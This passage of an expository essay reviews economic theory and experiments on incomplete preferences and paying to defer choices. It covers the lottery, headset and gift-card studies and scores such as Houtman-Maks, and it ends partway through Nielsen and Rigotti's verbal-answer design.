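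In *How vague can one be?*, Manzini and Mariotti (2004) impose formally the same condition on a person's preferences over "keeping her options open". They regard the first half as uncontroversial, because it would be contradictory to like a better than b and still prefer to leave the choice between them open. But they treat a person as undecided whenever she strictly prefers neither option, so their condition, unlike Danan's bonus, does not separate indifference from incompleteness.

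They describe the second half as a bias towards keeping one's options open, and give an example of someone without it. A man is planning a first date, a film followed by dinner. He worries that a cheap bar would make him look stingy and an expensive restaurant would make him look like he was trying too hard. One cinema is next to a place that has both. He can't decide which dinner is better, but he would still rather choose beforehand than go to that cinema and leave the choice open, because the uncertainty would spoil the film for him.

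Manzini and Mariotti argue that the second half becomes a matter of logic if we define preferences by choices alone. The man can pick the bar, pick the restaurant or postpone, and if he picks either place, he has by definition compared them. This definition is consistent, but it is little help in finding out whether his preferences have gaps, because it counts everyone who picks while undecided as decided.

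The assumptions that give an indifferent person no reason to wait can also give an undecided person none. Suppose Nora is certain that she will never find an exchange rate between pay and free time. She can take job A or job B now with slightly higher pay, or choose between the original jobs next month. If she waits, she will end up with a job she could have had at better pay. An undecided person in her position has a reason to wait only if she expects further thought to settle the question, which makes her incompleteness tentative, or if she dislikes picking without a ranking.

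Under dominant choice, by contrast, Nora defers whether or not she expects to make progress, because even with the extra pay, neither job is at least as good as the other. *Confidence as a Source of Deferral* (2018) draws a similar distinction between intrinsic reasons to defer, which concern only the person's present attitudes to the options, and other reasons, which concern what it will be like to decide later. Being unsure what to choose is an intrinsic reason.

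An experimenter could tell these two kinds of deferral apart by raising the bonus on both jobs equally. If Nora is waiting because she expects to find out which job is better, she should commit once the bonus exceeds what she hopes to gain by waiting. If she follows dominant choice, she keeps deferring however large the bonus is, because an equal increase leaves the jobs unranked.

### Applying the rule to every menu

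A rule of postponing whenever one is undecided also has consequences for larger menus. Manzini and Mariotti combine it with a "sure-thing" condition that they call uncontroversial: if a is better than b and c is better than d, then keeping a and c open is better than keeping b and d open. Together, the two requirements rule out preferences as ordinary as Nora's.

Nora is comparing four jobs: A (2, 7), B (7, 2), C (8, 3) and F (1, 6). She prefers C to B and A to F. She cannot rank A against B, or C against F.

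1. By the sure-thing condition, keeping A and C open is better than keeping B and F open.
2. By the postponement rule, {A, B} is better than either A or B alone, and {C, F} is better than either C or F alone.
3. Applying the sure-thing condition to these comparisons, keeping all four jobs open is better than {A, C} and also better than {B, F}.
4. By the postponement rule again, she must then be undecided between {A, C} and {B, F}. This contradicts step 1.

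The weak point seems to be step 3. Nora would never take B when C is available or F when A is, so having all four jobs open gives her nothing that A and C do not. Manzini and Mariotti defend the sure-thing condition by arguing that the better menu could turn out strictly better than the worse one, however the worse one turns out. That is true in step 1 but not in step 3, because no job among the four is strictly better than A or C. Someone who compares options on several criteria can follow a postponement rule for single pairs, but she cannot accept both requirements for all menus.

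Pejsachowicz and Toussaert (2017), in *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility*, reach a stronger result with different assumptions. They start from a complete ranking of menus that describes what a person does, and ask when it could come from an incomplete ranking together with a rule of cautious deferral: "Whenever in doubt, don't commit; just leave options open." They add two standard assumptions. Under independence, a person who prefers one menu to another still prefers it after both are mixed with a third menu in the same proportions. Under continuity, very small changes to the menus don't cause sudden jumps in her ranking.

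Under these assumptions, if there is even one pair she cannot rank, she must have a preference for flexibility everywhere. She can never strictly prefer a menu to a larger one that contains it, even when the options are unrelated to that pair.

This conflicts with what economists call preferences for self-control. A dieter, for example, may prefer a restaurant that serves only salad to one that also serves cake. If there is even one pair of options she cannot rank, she cannot hold this preference, follow cautious deferral and satisfy both assumptions. Many people put off hard decisions and also keep cake out of the house, and it is more plausible that they violate cautious deferral or one of the assumptions than that they secretly want the cake available. The result also means that an incomplete ranking can produce the same general preference for larger menus as taste uncertainty does, so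 an experimenter who observes only that preference cannot tell which of the two produced it.

### People who are undecided but pick anyway

Paying to defer is evidence of incompleteness if the assumptions above hold, but committing is not evidence of completeness. If Nora follows undominated choice and takes job A with the extra point of pay, her decision looks the same as Tom's or Ida's would, just as it did under forced choice.

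Someone with an unranked pair might commit for several reasons. She may expect no progress from further thought, or she may value the bonus more than any progress she expects. She may also complete her ranking on the spot. Gerasimou discusses a model by Dean in which a person with incomplete preferences and no status quo to fall back on always chooses something, using a completed version of her ranking.

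Some people may even prefer to commit *because* they are undecided. *Indecisiveness aversion and preference for commitment* (2012) models a person who fears that, whenever she is undecided, she will pick the option that turns out worst. She therefore prefers menus with fewer undominated options. Faced with A and B, she would like the choice removed and might take A today without any bonus.

*On the aversion to incomplete preferences* distinguishes instrumental from intrinsic aversion. Suppose Nora is also offered job H, which scores (9, 9) and beats both A and B. If her aversion is instrumental, being unable to rank A and B does not bother her, because she will take H. If it is intrinsic, having A and B on the menu makes the menu worse for her, even though she will take neither. Both forms can keep an undecided person from postponing when the unranked options are the best ones available.

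The number of deferrals gives at most a lower bound on how many people have incomplete preferences. For example, 40 of 100 subjects might be unable to rank the two options on offer. If 10 of these 40 give up a bonus to defer and everyone else commits, the experimenter can conclude that at least 10 subjects have incomplete preferences. She cannot tell from their decisions that 30 of the 90 who committed also do. Based on the deferrals alone, the true share could be anywhere from 10 to 100 per cent. If she doubles the bonus and only 4 people defer, the lower bound falls to 4 per cent, although nobody's preferences have changed.

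Even the lower bound assumes that all 10 deferred because they were undecided. If 3 of them deferred because they expected to learn something about their tastes, the bound falls to 7. Offering more pairs will identify people who defer only occasionally, but not someone who always picks when she is undecided. To find her unranked pairs, an experimenter would have to test how her picks respond to small improvements to the options.

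## How deferral experiments have been run

Danan and Ziegelmeyer tested Danan's bonus argument on choices between a lottery and a sure sum of money. Subjects could postpone a choice for a week by giving up a small bonus. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues offered menus of up to five headphone models and charged a fee for deferring. Subjects made their final choice at the end of the same session. The researchers also showed the same menus to other subjects who could not defer, to compare forced and unforced choices.

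### A lottery, a sure sum and a week's delay

Danan and Ziegelmeyer kept the options simple so that complexity would not affect the results. As Danan (2005) explains in the summary of his dissertation, each lottery had two equally likely gains, and the alternative was a sure gain. Call the lottery p and the sure sum q. Let p* be the lottery with a small fixed amount added to both gains, and q* the sure sum with the same amount added. The experiment then runs as follows:

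1. The experimenters recruit subjects for two sessions, a week apart.
2. In the first session, a subject can commit to p*, commit to q*, or keep the choice between p and q open.
3. She makes this decision for a number of lotteries and sums.
4. In the second session, the experimenters draw one of her decisions at random. If she committed, she receives what she committed to. If she kept the choice open, she now picks p or q and receives that.

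A subject cannot change a commitment in the second session. The reward comes a week later whatever she decided, so impatience gives her no reason to commit. Only one decision is drawn for payment, so she can treat each one as if it were the only one. If every decision paid out, she might choose a mixture of lotteries and sure sums to spread her risk.

Bouacida (2021), in *Identifying Choice Correspondences*, notes that the experiment used a bracketing procedure. In such a procedure, the experimenter varies the sure sum to close in on the points where a subject's decision changes. Suppose a lottery pays €10 or €30 and the bonus is €0.50. The experimenter begins with a sum so low that the subject takes the lottery and one so high that she takes the sum. After that, he keeps trying the midpoint between two sums that produced different decisions. With invented answers, the result might look like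 this:

| Sure sum | Asked | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| €12.00 | 1st | Commits to the lottery |
| €13.25 | 6th | Commits to the lottery |
| €14.50 | 4th | Keeps the choice open |
| €17.00 | 3rd | Keeps the choice open |
| €18.25 | 7th | Keeps the choice open |
| €19.50 | 5th | Commits to the sure sum |
| €22.00 | 2nd | Commits to the sure sum |

Seven questions place the lower end of her range between €13.25 and €14.50 and the upper end between €18.25 and €19.50. The range is therefore between €3.75 and €6.25 wide. Someone with complete preferences would switch from the lottery to the sure sum without ever keeping the choice open.

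Bracketing takes fewer questions, but an early mistake can badly distort the result. If this subject had carelessly taken the lottery at €17, the experimenter would have searched only above that sum and missed most of her range. The measured range will probably also be too narrow, because near either end of her actual range she almost prefers one option already. She can expect little benefit from another week's thought there, so €0.50 may be enough to make her commit.

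An earlier paper on this approach, Danan and Ziegelmeyer's *Are preferences incomplete?* (2004), found some incompleteness in two thirds of the subjects whose choices fitted the underlying theory. The average measure of incompleteness was about 17 per cent, significantly more than 10 per cent. The natural scale for this measure would be the width of the range of sure sums that a subject could not compare with a lottery, as a share of the gap between the lottery's two gains. If the paper used that scale, the average range for a lottery over €10 and €30 would be €3.40 wide. The paper found no significant link between how risky a lottery was and how easily subjects could compare it with sure sums.

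The two-thirds figure leaves out subjects whose choices did not fit the theory, such as someone who takes a sure €15 over a lottery but takes the same lottery over a sure €18. If a third of all subjects had been excluded for this reason, two thirds of the rest would be only 44 per cent of all subjects.

In the 2006 paper, Danan and Ziegelmeyer add that risk aversion persists when preferences are allowed to be incomplete. The subject in the table has incomplete preferences and is also risk averse. She does not rank the lottery against €17, but she would take a sure €19.50 over a lottery that pays €20 on average.

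### Five headsets and 26 menus

Costa-Gomes and colleagues ran their experiment at the University of St Andrews in 2013–14 and again in 2018. They chose five headsets that cost about the same but were hard to compare. Some were basic models from well-known brands, while others had better features but came from less familiar brands. Subjects read the online retailer's bullet-point descriptions and could not look up reviews online.

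Five headsets make 26 menus of two or more: ten pairs, ten menus of three, five menus of four and the full set. Every subject went through all 26 menus and could not return to an earlier one. The order was random but the same for everyone in a session. In the free-choice group, each menu included the answer "I'm not choosing now". The forced-choice group had to pick a headset every time.

After the last menu, the experimenters drew one menu at random for each subject, reminded her of her decision there and asked for a final pick. One subject in four won the headset she finally picked. Every subject started with some money. A winner lost part of it if she had deferred at the menu drawn, and a larger part if she had picked one headset there and then switched to another. Subjects who did not win kept all their money.

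| | Lottery experiment | Headsets, 2013–14 | Headsets, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options on a menu | A lottery and a sure sum | 1 to 5 headsets | 2 to 5 headsets |
| Cost of deferring | The bonus | £1 | £0.50 |
| Cost of changing a pick | Not possible | £4 | £6 |
| Starting money | None needed | £7 | £8 |
| Final choice | A week later | Same session, after trying the headsets | Same session, with no new information |
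| Who receives a prize | Every subject | One in four | One in four |

In 2013–14, subjects knew they could try the headsets on the drawn menu before their final pick. Costa-Gomes and colleagues accept that some deferrals in that version could have been a rational purchase of information. In 2018 they removed the trial and changed the fees partly to make up for its removal.

Since only one menu counted and only one subject in four won, someone who deferred at all 26 menus in 2018 would lose only 12.5p in fees on average. These odds don't affect a subject who defers to make a better choice later, because the better choice also matters only if she wins and that menu comes up. But they make deferring more attractive to someone who wants to avoid thinking, since she saves effort at every menu and the fee almost never applies. Costa-Gomes and colleagues note that an urge to avoid choosing could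 explain deferrals in the 2018 version.

### Why changing a pick must cost more than deferring

Suppose a subject in 2018 could not choose between two headsets but expected to know which she preferred by the end of the session. Deferring would cost her £0.50 if she won. She could instead pick one headset now and change it later if she turned out to prefer the other. If she was equally likely to end up preferring either, picking now would cost her £3 on average, so she would do better to defer.

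Now swap the fees, so that deferring costs £6 and changing costs £0.50. The placeholder costs £0.25 on average, and no undecided subject who understands the rules would defer. The experimenter would mistake her placeholder for a preference. Equal fees have the same problem. If both are £1, the placeholder costs £0.50 on average and deferring costs £1. For someone who would pay to correct a wrong pick, deferring is the cheaper course only if

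chance that the placeholder is wrong × cost of changing it > cost of deferring.

With two equally promising headsets, deferring therefore pays only if changing costs more than twice as much, which it did in both versions. The ratio of the two costs also determines how unsure a subject must be before deferring pays. Someone 80 per cent confident in her pick should pick in the 2013–14 version, where she would expect to lose £0.80 by picking and deferring cost £1. With the same preferences, she should defer in the 2018 version, where she would expect to lose £1.20 by picking and deferring cost £0.50.

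She may also keep a wrong pick. If the other headset turns out to be worth only £2 more to her, she will not pay £6 to switch, and her placeholder costs her £1 on average. In 2018, deferring was still worthwhile at that difference, but it would not have been at a difference of less than £1, so a subject who expected the two headsets to turn out almost equally good had no financial reason to defer.

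Danan and Ziegelmeyer avoided the placeholder problem by not letting subjects change their choices. Costa-Gomes and colleagues allowed changes but charged for them, and compare their design to a shop with a strict returns policy. The charge also gives the forced-choice group a reason to take the 26 menus seriously. The prize depends on the final pick, so if changes were free, these subjects could click on anything and wait until the end to think about their choice.

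### How many people deferred

Costa-Gomes and colleagues analysed 154 free-choice subjects, and 35 per cent deferred at least once. Those who deferred did so often, at an average of 12.5 menus in 2013–14 and 11.5 in 2018. Eight subjects deferred at every menu or all but one or two.

Across all free-choice subjects, the average number of menus deferred was 3.8 in 2013–14 and 4.8 in 2018. Together these figures imply that about 30 per cent of subjects deferred at least once in 2013–14 and about 41 per cent in 2018, a difference that is not statistically significant. The chance to try the headsets may still have had an effect, because the 2018 version both removed that chance and halved the fee, and the two changes could have offset each other.

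The 35 per cent is also hard to compare with Danan and Ziegelmeyer's two thirds. Bracketing searches for sums at which a subject is undecided, so it is likely to find some if they exist. Five fixed headsets might not include a pair that a subject cannot rank, even if she would have trouble ranking many other products.

### Whether free picks were more consistent

Costa-Gomes and colleagues checked whether each subject's active choices satisfied the weak axiom of revealed preference and a stronger axiom that also rules out longer cycles. An example of such a cycle is choosing x from {x, y, z}, y from {y, z, v} and v from {x, v}. Every subject who violated the stronger axiom also violated the weak one.

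| Both versions combined | Forced choice | Free choice |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 128 | 154 |
| Made fully consistent active choices | 57% | 71% |
| Random choosers who would also pass | About 0% | 10% |
| Difference | 57 points | 61 points |

The gap between 71 and 57 per cent is significant at the 5 per cent level in the combined data. The gap was also 14 points in each version, but neither version was large enough for it to be significant at that level.

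Part of the gap arises because free-choice subjects make fewer picks, which leaves fewer chances for two picks to conflict. Someone who always defers passes automatically. To correct for this, Costa-Gomes and colleagues simulated people who choose at random, using only the menus at which each subject had made an active choice. They then subtracted the simulated pass rate from the real one, following a method of the economist Reinhard Selten. The correction reduces the advantage of free choice from 14 points to about 4, so most of the original difference is what one would expect from fewer picks alone.

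Some of the inconsistency under forced choice also seems to come from early in the session. The odds that a forced-choice subject made an inconsistent pick fell by about 5 per cent with each new menu, while the free-choice group showed no significant improvement. Dropping everyone's first five decisions narrows the gap between the groups from 14 points to 8. Costa-Gomes and colleagues suggest that people may work out their preferences as they go along. The forced-choice data include the picks people make before they have done so, whereas people who can defer may do so on those early menus.

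In early 2018 they also ran an experiment in Alicante using all 15 pairs of six lotteries. Subjects who deferred had significantly fewer cycles in their picks than those who could have deferred but did not, and than those who had to choose. But the free-choice and forced-choice groups did not differ significantly overall. The advantage of free choice may therefore depend on the type of option, or on having menus of more than two options.

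### Counting the decisions that do not fit

Testing an axiom shows only whether a subject's decisions satisfy it. The Houtman-Maks score measures how far her decisions are from fitting a given model, by counting the fewest that must be dropped for the rest to fit. Costa-Gomes and colleagues illustrate it with a subject who makes four decisions about headsets x, y and z. She chooses x from {x, y}, z from {x, z}, z from {y, z} and y from {x, y, z}.

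To find her score under utility maximisation, go through the six possible rankings without ties and count the decisions that conflict with each.

| Ranking, best first | Menus where her decision does not fit | Number |
|---|---|---|
| z, x, y | {x, y, z} | 1 |
| z, y, x | {x, y}, {x, y, z} | 2 |
| x, z, y | {x, z}, {x, y, z} | 2 |
| y, z, x | {x, y}, {y, z} | 2 |
| x, y, z | {x, z}, {y, z}, {x, y, z} | 3 |
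| y, x, z | {x, y}, {x, z}, {y, z} | 3 |

Her score is 1, because dropping only her pick from {x, y, z} leaves three decisions that fit the ranking z, x, y. A related measure, the Swaps index, also accounts for how bad the misfit is. She scores 2 on that index, because two headsets ranked above y were on the menu when she chose y.

For active choices alone, the average Houtman-Maks score was 0.88 in the forced-choice group and 0.65 in the free-choice group. Simulated subjects who pick at random from each of the 26 menus score about 11, so most people in both groups were very close to maximising some ranking.

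Ties can inflate the score. Someone who likes x and y equally, and both more than z, might take x from {x, y} and y from {x, y, z}. She scores 1 even though she never took an option worse than another available one. Bouacida makes this point about experiments that record a single pick. Charging a fee for deferring does not solve the problem, because an indifferent person still picks an option.

The score can also cover deferrals. Under utility maximisation a person never defers, so every deferral counts as a decision to drop. Under dominant choice, a deferral fits whenever no option on the menu is at least as good as all the others. A second person, for example, defers from {x, y} and {x, y, z}, takes x from {x, z} and takes y from {y, z}. Her score is 2 under utility maximisation, because both deferrals must be dropped, and 0 under dominant choice, because all four decisions fit if x and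 y are unranked and both are better than z.

If she had taken x from {x, y, z} instead of deferring, both scores would be 1, because utility maximisation would not account for her deferral from {x, y} and dominant choice would not account for her choice from {x, y, z}. Costa-Gomes and colleagues count such ties in favour of utility maximisation. They also require at least one unranked pair in the dominant-choice model. Otherwise that model would include every strict ranking as a special case and could never fit worse than utility maximisation.

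Dominant choice fitted 81 per cent of the deferring subjects better than utility maximisation did, and it fitted 30 per cent of them perfectly. I would put less weight on the 81 per cent, because each deferral counts as an error under utility maximisation, so a person who defers at a dozen menus starts with at least 12 errors.

 

A perfect fit is harder, because one pick or deferral in the wrong place rules it out. But someone who defers at all 26 menus also fits perfectly, with a ranking that leaves every pair unranked, and each version had at least one such subject. That person might be unable to compare any of the headsets, or might not have wanted to spend time on them. In the whole free-choice group, utility maximisation perfectly fitted 44 per cent of subjects and dominant choice another 10 per cent. The total of 54 per cent is slightly below the 57 per cent of forced-choice subjects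 whom utility maximisation fitted perfectly. Costa-Gomes and colleagues say that a good fit does not prove that incomplete preferences caused the deferrals.

### Recovering one subject's ranking

When dominant choice fits a subject perfectly, the experimenter can read off which headsets she ranks and which she does not. Costa-Gomes and colleagues show this for one free-choice subject, calling the headsets v, w, x, y and z:

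1. She took v from {v, w, y}, so she prefers v to both w and y.
2. She took z from {z, w, y}, so she also prefers z to both w and y.
3. She deferred from {v, z}, so v and z are unranked.
4. She deferred from {v, w, y, z} too. This fits, because v and z are the only candidates for best on that menu.
5. Her other decisions show that she prefers x to y and does not rank x against v, w or z.

Under this ranking, she can choose v or z only from menus whose other options are w, y or both, and she can choose x only from {x, y}. Even if she also ranks w against y, she can choose from at most eight menus, so the model requires her to defer on at least 18 of the 26.

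Step 3 depends on the model, so if she deferred from {v, z} because she was tired, the experimenter would still record an unranked pair. Her other decisions offer some protection against this error, since someone who defers whenever she is tired would be unlikely to match the model at all 26 menus.

### Deferring when there is only one option

The 2013–14 version also included five menus with a single headset each. Deferring at these menus made no financial sense, because the subject would end up with the same headset and, if she won, pay £1. The fee did not buy her any information either, since she could try the headset without deferring before the final phase ended.

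Even so, 58 free-choice subjects deferred at one or more of these menus. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded all 58, arguing that these decisions made their deferrals at larger menus hard to interpret. By their sample figures, 147 free-choice subjects had passed the quiz on the instructions, so this removed about 39 per cent of them. Some may have misunderstood the rules despite passing the quiz, and others may have deferred to show that they did not like the headset.

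If these 58 people had been included, the share of free-choice subjects in 2013–14 who deferred at least once, counting the one-headset menus, would have been about 58 per cent instead of 30. The 2018 version had no one-headset menus, so the experimenters could not identify people who would have deferred at them, and any such people are still in the results. However, subjects in that version earned £2 for correct quiz answers and may have read the instructions more carefully.

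The exclusion also affects the comparison between groups. Forced-choice subjects could not defer at a one-headset menu, so none were excluded for this reason. The free-choice group lost people who may have been confused or careless, and this alone could make the remaining subjects look more consistent. Costa-Gomes and colleagues report that their main results hold, with higher statistical significance, when they include both these subjects and the few they had excluded for choosing at random. This supports the direction of the result but does not establish why people deferred.

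The one-headset menus are worth keeping in any study that copies this design. They take little time, and a deferral on one of them is the clearest sign that a subject is deferring for some reason other than difficulty comparing headsets.

### Other ways to set up deferral

In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), subjects chose from menus of two or more lotteries and risked losing up to 10 per cent of their total earnings if they deferred. They did not have to wait a week, and they could not pay to change an earlier pick. The design keeps the varied menus of the headset experiments and avoids the placeholder problem. According to the paper, a subject might pay to defer because she has no most preferred lottery on the menu, or because she finds it too much effort to work out which one it is. Charging a fee does not by itself distinguish between these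 two reasons.

Feldman and Zhou (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Indecisiveness in Choice*, registered a design in which subjects can defer some of the decisions in a choice list, a series of decisions in which one option gets steadily better. Their lotteries have prizes of $30, $10 and $2, and the chance of winning $30 rises down the list. Each subject sees the prizes framed both as gains and as losses. They planned for 117 subjects.

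A simplified list might offer $10 for sure against a lottery that pays $30 with some chance and $2 otherwise. Suppose a subject takes the $10 when the chance of $30 is 30 per cent or less, defers at 40 and 50 per cent, and takes the lottery from 60 per cent upwards. The lottery improves slightly with each row, so with complete preferences she could be indifferent in one row at most. Deferring in two rows therefore suggests a range of chances over which she either has no ranking or does not notice the difference.

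In this design, if the computer draws a deferred row for payment, the subject must choose a random mixture of the two options that gives each some chance. She cannot use the delay to think and then take the option she prefers. This removes one motive for deferring, but some people may defer simply because they like to randomise. The registry entry, last updated in October 2022, lists no results, data or paper.

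## Recording indifference separately from "I don't know"

Subjects in the headset experiments could pick one headset or defer, so someone who liked two headsets equally had no way to report it. If she deferred because that seemed closest to "either is fine", her deferral looked like a failure to rank the two. A separate answer for indifference should make deferrals easier to interpret, as long as people use it only for indifference. Experimenters have tried letting subjects pick several options, paying them a bonus for each extra pick, and asking them to say in words that two options rank the same.

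### Picking several options at once

Gerasimou's *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (2021) extended the headset design by letting subjects pick as many options from a menu as they liked. The options were six bundles of two £10 gift cards, for supermarkets, coffee shops, a bookshop and restaurants in St Andrews. Each card appeared in two bundles, which made some choices fairly hard. Every subject saw 50 menus: all 15 with two bundles, all 20 with three and all 15 with four.

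A forced-choice group and a free-choice group each had 141 subjects. Only the free-choice group could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the computer drew one menu for each subject, who received some cash and a bundle from that menu.

| Her decision at the drawn menu | How she gets a bundle | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Picked some options, now takes one of them | Her own choice | £2.40 |
| Picked some options, now takes a different one | Her own choice | £1.20 |
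| Picked every option | Random draw | £2.40 |
| Deferred | Her own choice | £2.10 |

Suppose a subject values bundles a and b at £16 each and c at £13. On the menu {a, b} she can safely pick both, because the random draw gives her a bundle worth £16 either way. On {a, b, c}, picking everything gives her a bundle worth £15 on average, while picking only a and b guarantees her one worth £16. Someone with complete preferences should therefore pick everything only if she is indifferent between all the options.

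But she gains nothing by reporting a tie. If she picks only a from {a, b}, she gets the same £16 and the same cash with one click fewer, so some ties will go unrecorded. The rule also does little to discourage people from reporting near-ties as ties. If b were worth £15.80 to her, picking both would cost her 10p on average, and only if that menu came up.

The argument also assumes complete preferences. If Nora cannot rank a and b, she may pick both and let the draw decide, which saves her the 30p that deferring would cost. Gerasimou acknowledges this possibility, and there is some sign of it in his data. Subjects picked everything at 8.5 per cent of menus when they had to choose and at 6.9 per cent when they could defer. He suggests that people who cannot put off a hard decision are more likely to pick everything. If so, some subjects who pick everything when they cannot defer are unable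 to rank the options, not indifferent between them. But the two groups may also have differed in other ways, because the free-choice sessions took place in September 2019 and the forced-choice sessions in January 2020 and September 2021.

### A free way to postpone

Someone who picks some but not all of the options can still choose among her picks at the end. Gerasimou considers the criticism that she could therefore include inferior options without penalty. He replies that she would gain nothing by doing so and would waste time and effort.

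This is a good reply for subjects with complete preferences, but an undecided subject does gain something. Suppose Nora cannot rank a and b but prefers both to c. On {a, b, c} she can pick a and b, decide between them at the end of the session and keep the full £2.40. Deferring would give her the same choice but leave her with 30p less. Her picks would look like indifference between a and b. On {a, b}, picking both leads to the random draw, so she has to pay to defer the choice.

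The answers are what one would expect if some subjects did this. Free-choice subjects deferred at 12 per cent of two-option menus, 7 per cent of three-option menus and 4 per cent of four-option menus. On four-option menus, they picked exactly three options 27 per cent of the time and all four only 2.5 per cent of the time.

One innocent explanation is that people liked three of the bundles and disliked the fourth. Another is that deferrals can become rarer on larger menus under dominant choice. Someone who has one clear favourite among the six bundles and cannot rank the other five would defer at 10 of the 15 two-option menus but only 5 of the 15 four-option menus, because more of the larger menus include her favourite.

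Gerasimou also checked whether subjects behaved as if they always preferred a larger set of options, and almost nobody did. But his check counts how often they picked every option, and someone who wants to keep her options open should avoid doing so because it leaves the decision to chance. Under another payment rule he mentions, the computer would draw at random from whatever the subject had picked, removing the free way to postpone choosing. He did not use that rule because he wanted to stay close to the headset design. Under the rule he used, the two-option menus give the clearest evidence.

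### Scoring a set of picks

The Houtman-Maks score counts decisions that do not fit a model. When subjects can pick several options, a decision can also fit partly. Gerasimou measures the misfit at each menu with the Jaccard distance, a standard measure of how much two sets differ:

distance = 1 − (number of options in both sets) ÷ (number of options in either set).

One set contains the subject's picks and the other contains the options the model predicts. If a ∼ b and both are better than c, utility maximisation predicts that the subject will pick both a and b from {a, b, c}.

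| Her decision | Options in both sets | Options in either set | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| a, b and c | 2 | 3 | 1/3 |
| a | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| b and c | 1 | 3 | 2/3 |
| c | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Defers | 0 | 2 | 1 |

An all-or-nothing score would give 1 to every decision except the first. For each ranking a model allows, a computer program adds up the subject's distances over all 50 menus. The lowest total is the subject's score for that model. Six options have 4,683 complete rankings, with or without ties, and more than 200,000 transitive rankings with gaps.

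Gerasimou counts a subject as well explained if her best model has a total of 5 or less, a tenth of the maximum. Simulated subjects who picked at random never scored below about 14. He excluded nine people who always deferred or always picked everything, which left 273.

| Best model, if within 5 | Forced choice | Free choice | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility maximisation | 61 (44%) | 30 (22%) | 91 (33%) |
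| Undominated choice | 16 (12%) | 7 (5%) | 23 (8%) |
| Dominant choice | 0 | 37 (27%) | 37 (14%) |
| None | 61 (44%) | 61 (45%) | 122 (45%) |

In the summary of the data he deposited in 2026, Gerasimou reports that these models explain around 55 per cent of subjects well across the two groups combined, 33 per cent by utility maximisation and 22 per cent by incomplete preferences. Among subjects who could defer, incomplete preferences were the better explanation for 33 per cent and utility maximisation for 22 per cent. These free-choice figures are more relevant here, because forced-choice subjects had no direct way to report an unranked pair.

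When utility maximisation was not the best model, its score was on average 1.4 points worse than the best model's in the forced-choice group and 5.7 points worse in the free-choice group. Because the forced-choice gap is so small, the 12 per cent of subjects in that group assigned to undominated choice are weak evidence of incompleteness. Part of the free-choice gap comes from counting deferrals as errors, as it did with the headsets.

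### How stable the classification is

The 55 per cent depends on the score and the cut-off. With the all-or-nothing score and the same cut-off of 5, the share falls to about 39 per cent. An early draft covered only the forced-choice group. It used the all-or-nothing score with a cut-off of 15, and utility maximisation alone explained 72 per cent of that group.

Gerasimou also split each subject's 50 decisions into the first and last 25 and fitted the models to each half. In the forced-choice group, 50 of the 77 well-explained subjects had the same best model in both halves and overall. In the free-choice group, only 15 of 74 did. Another 17 moved from one of the incomplete-preference models to utility maximisation, which suggests that they worked out their preferences as they went along, but 8 moved the other way. Some instability is expected because a subject who deferred five times may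 have done so mostly in one half. Even so, it is uncertain how well the fitted model describes any one free-choice subject.

For each of the 37 subjects whom the dominant-choice model fitted best, Gerasimou simulated 10,000 people who deferred at the same menus as the subject but otherwise picked at random. All 37 subjects fitted the model better than at least 97.5 per cent of their simulated counterparts, usually by more than 10 points. So their active choices followed a ranking, and the model did not fit merely because it allows deferral.

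Of these 37 subjects, 30 had both ties and unranked pairs in their best-fitting ranking. Such a person might pick both bundles from {a, b} but defer from {a, c}. Gerasimou describes this result as the first empirical evidence of the distinction the theory predicts. Undominated choice cannot supply such evidence, because it predicts the same choices if ties are relabelled as unranked pairs.

### Deferral and consistency

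Just over half of the free-choice subjects deferred at least once, and these subjects deferred at about 7 of the 50 menus on average. In the headset experiments, only 35 per cent deferred, but they did so at about 12 of 26 menus. The goods and fees also differed, so it is hard to say how much being able to pick several options reduced the number of deferrals per person.

Free-choice subjects were again more consistent. The active choices of 13 per cent of them fitted a complete ranking perfectly, compared with 4 per cent in the forced-choice group. In the headset experiments, most of the advantage of free choice disappeared after Costa-Gomes and colleagues allowed for free-choice subjects making fewer picks. The advantage remained in this experiment because, with 50 menus and several possible picks at each, choosing at random almost never produced a perfect fit.

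Within the free-choice group, 14 of the 69 people who deferred were perfectly consistent, compared with 3 of the 66 who never deferred. Those who never deferred were about as consistent as the forced-choice group. Deferring may have let people avoid the menus on which they would have contradicted themselves, or people who defer may be more careful.

### A bonus for each extra pick

An indifferent subject in Gerasimou's experiment gains nothing by reporting a tie. Bouacida solves this problem by paying a fixed bonus for every option a subject picks beyond the first. The options were four tasks. Each subject chose from every menu of these tasks, and the experimenter assigned her one of her picks at random to carry out. Someone who is indifferent between two tasks has a strict reason to pick both, since she earns the bonus and doesn't mind which task she gets.

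The weakness is that she also has a reason to add a task she likes slightly less. Suppose the bonus is 10p and she would pay up to 15p to do task x instead of task y. Picking both gives her an even chance of y, which costs her 7.5p on average, and she earns 10p. She will therefore pick both, although she strictly prefers x. In general, she adds a second option whenever

difference in value < 2 × bonus.

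The problem is worse on larger menus. If she already picks three equally good tasks, adding a fourth gives her only a one-in-four chance of getting it, so she will add a task that is up to 40p worse.

An experimenter can reduce this error by lowering the bonus, or offer two bonuses and see which double picks disappear at the lower one. But if the bonus is too small, subjects may not bother to collect it. Bouacida's method tends to record weak preferences as ties, while Gerasimou's, which has no bonus, tends to miss some real ties. Gerasimou adds that the bonus design does not penalise subjects for inconsistent choices, whereas his own charges them for changing their minds.

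Lowering the bonus does not distinguish incomplete preferences from indifference. If Nora cannot rank x and y, she may pick both at any bonus, because she regards neither outcome as worse. Tom would do the same because he is indifferent. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to add a separate answer for people who cannot rank the options.

### Four answers in words

Nielsen and Rigotti asked people directly. Their main sample consisted of 639 Americans recruited online, who compared gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble, for example, paid $14 if the word was not a verb and $2 if it was. Subjects compared 25 gambles with this one and the same 25 with a second reference gamble that paid $9 or $11. For each comparison, they could choose one of four answers:

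- I rank Gamble 1 above Gamble 2.
- I rank Gamble 2 above Gamble 1.
- I rank Gambles 1 and 2 exactly the same.
- I don't know how I rank Gambles 1 and 2.

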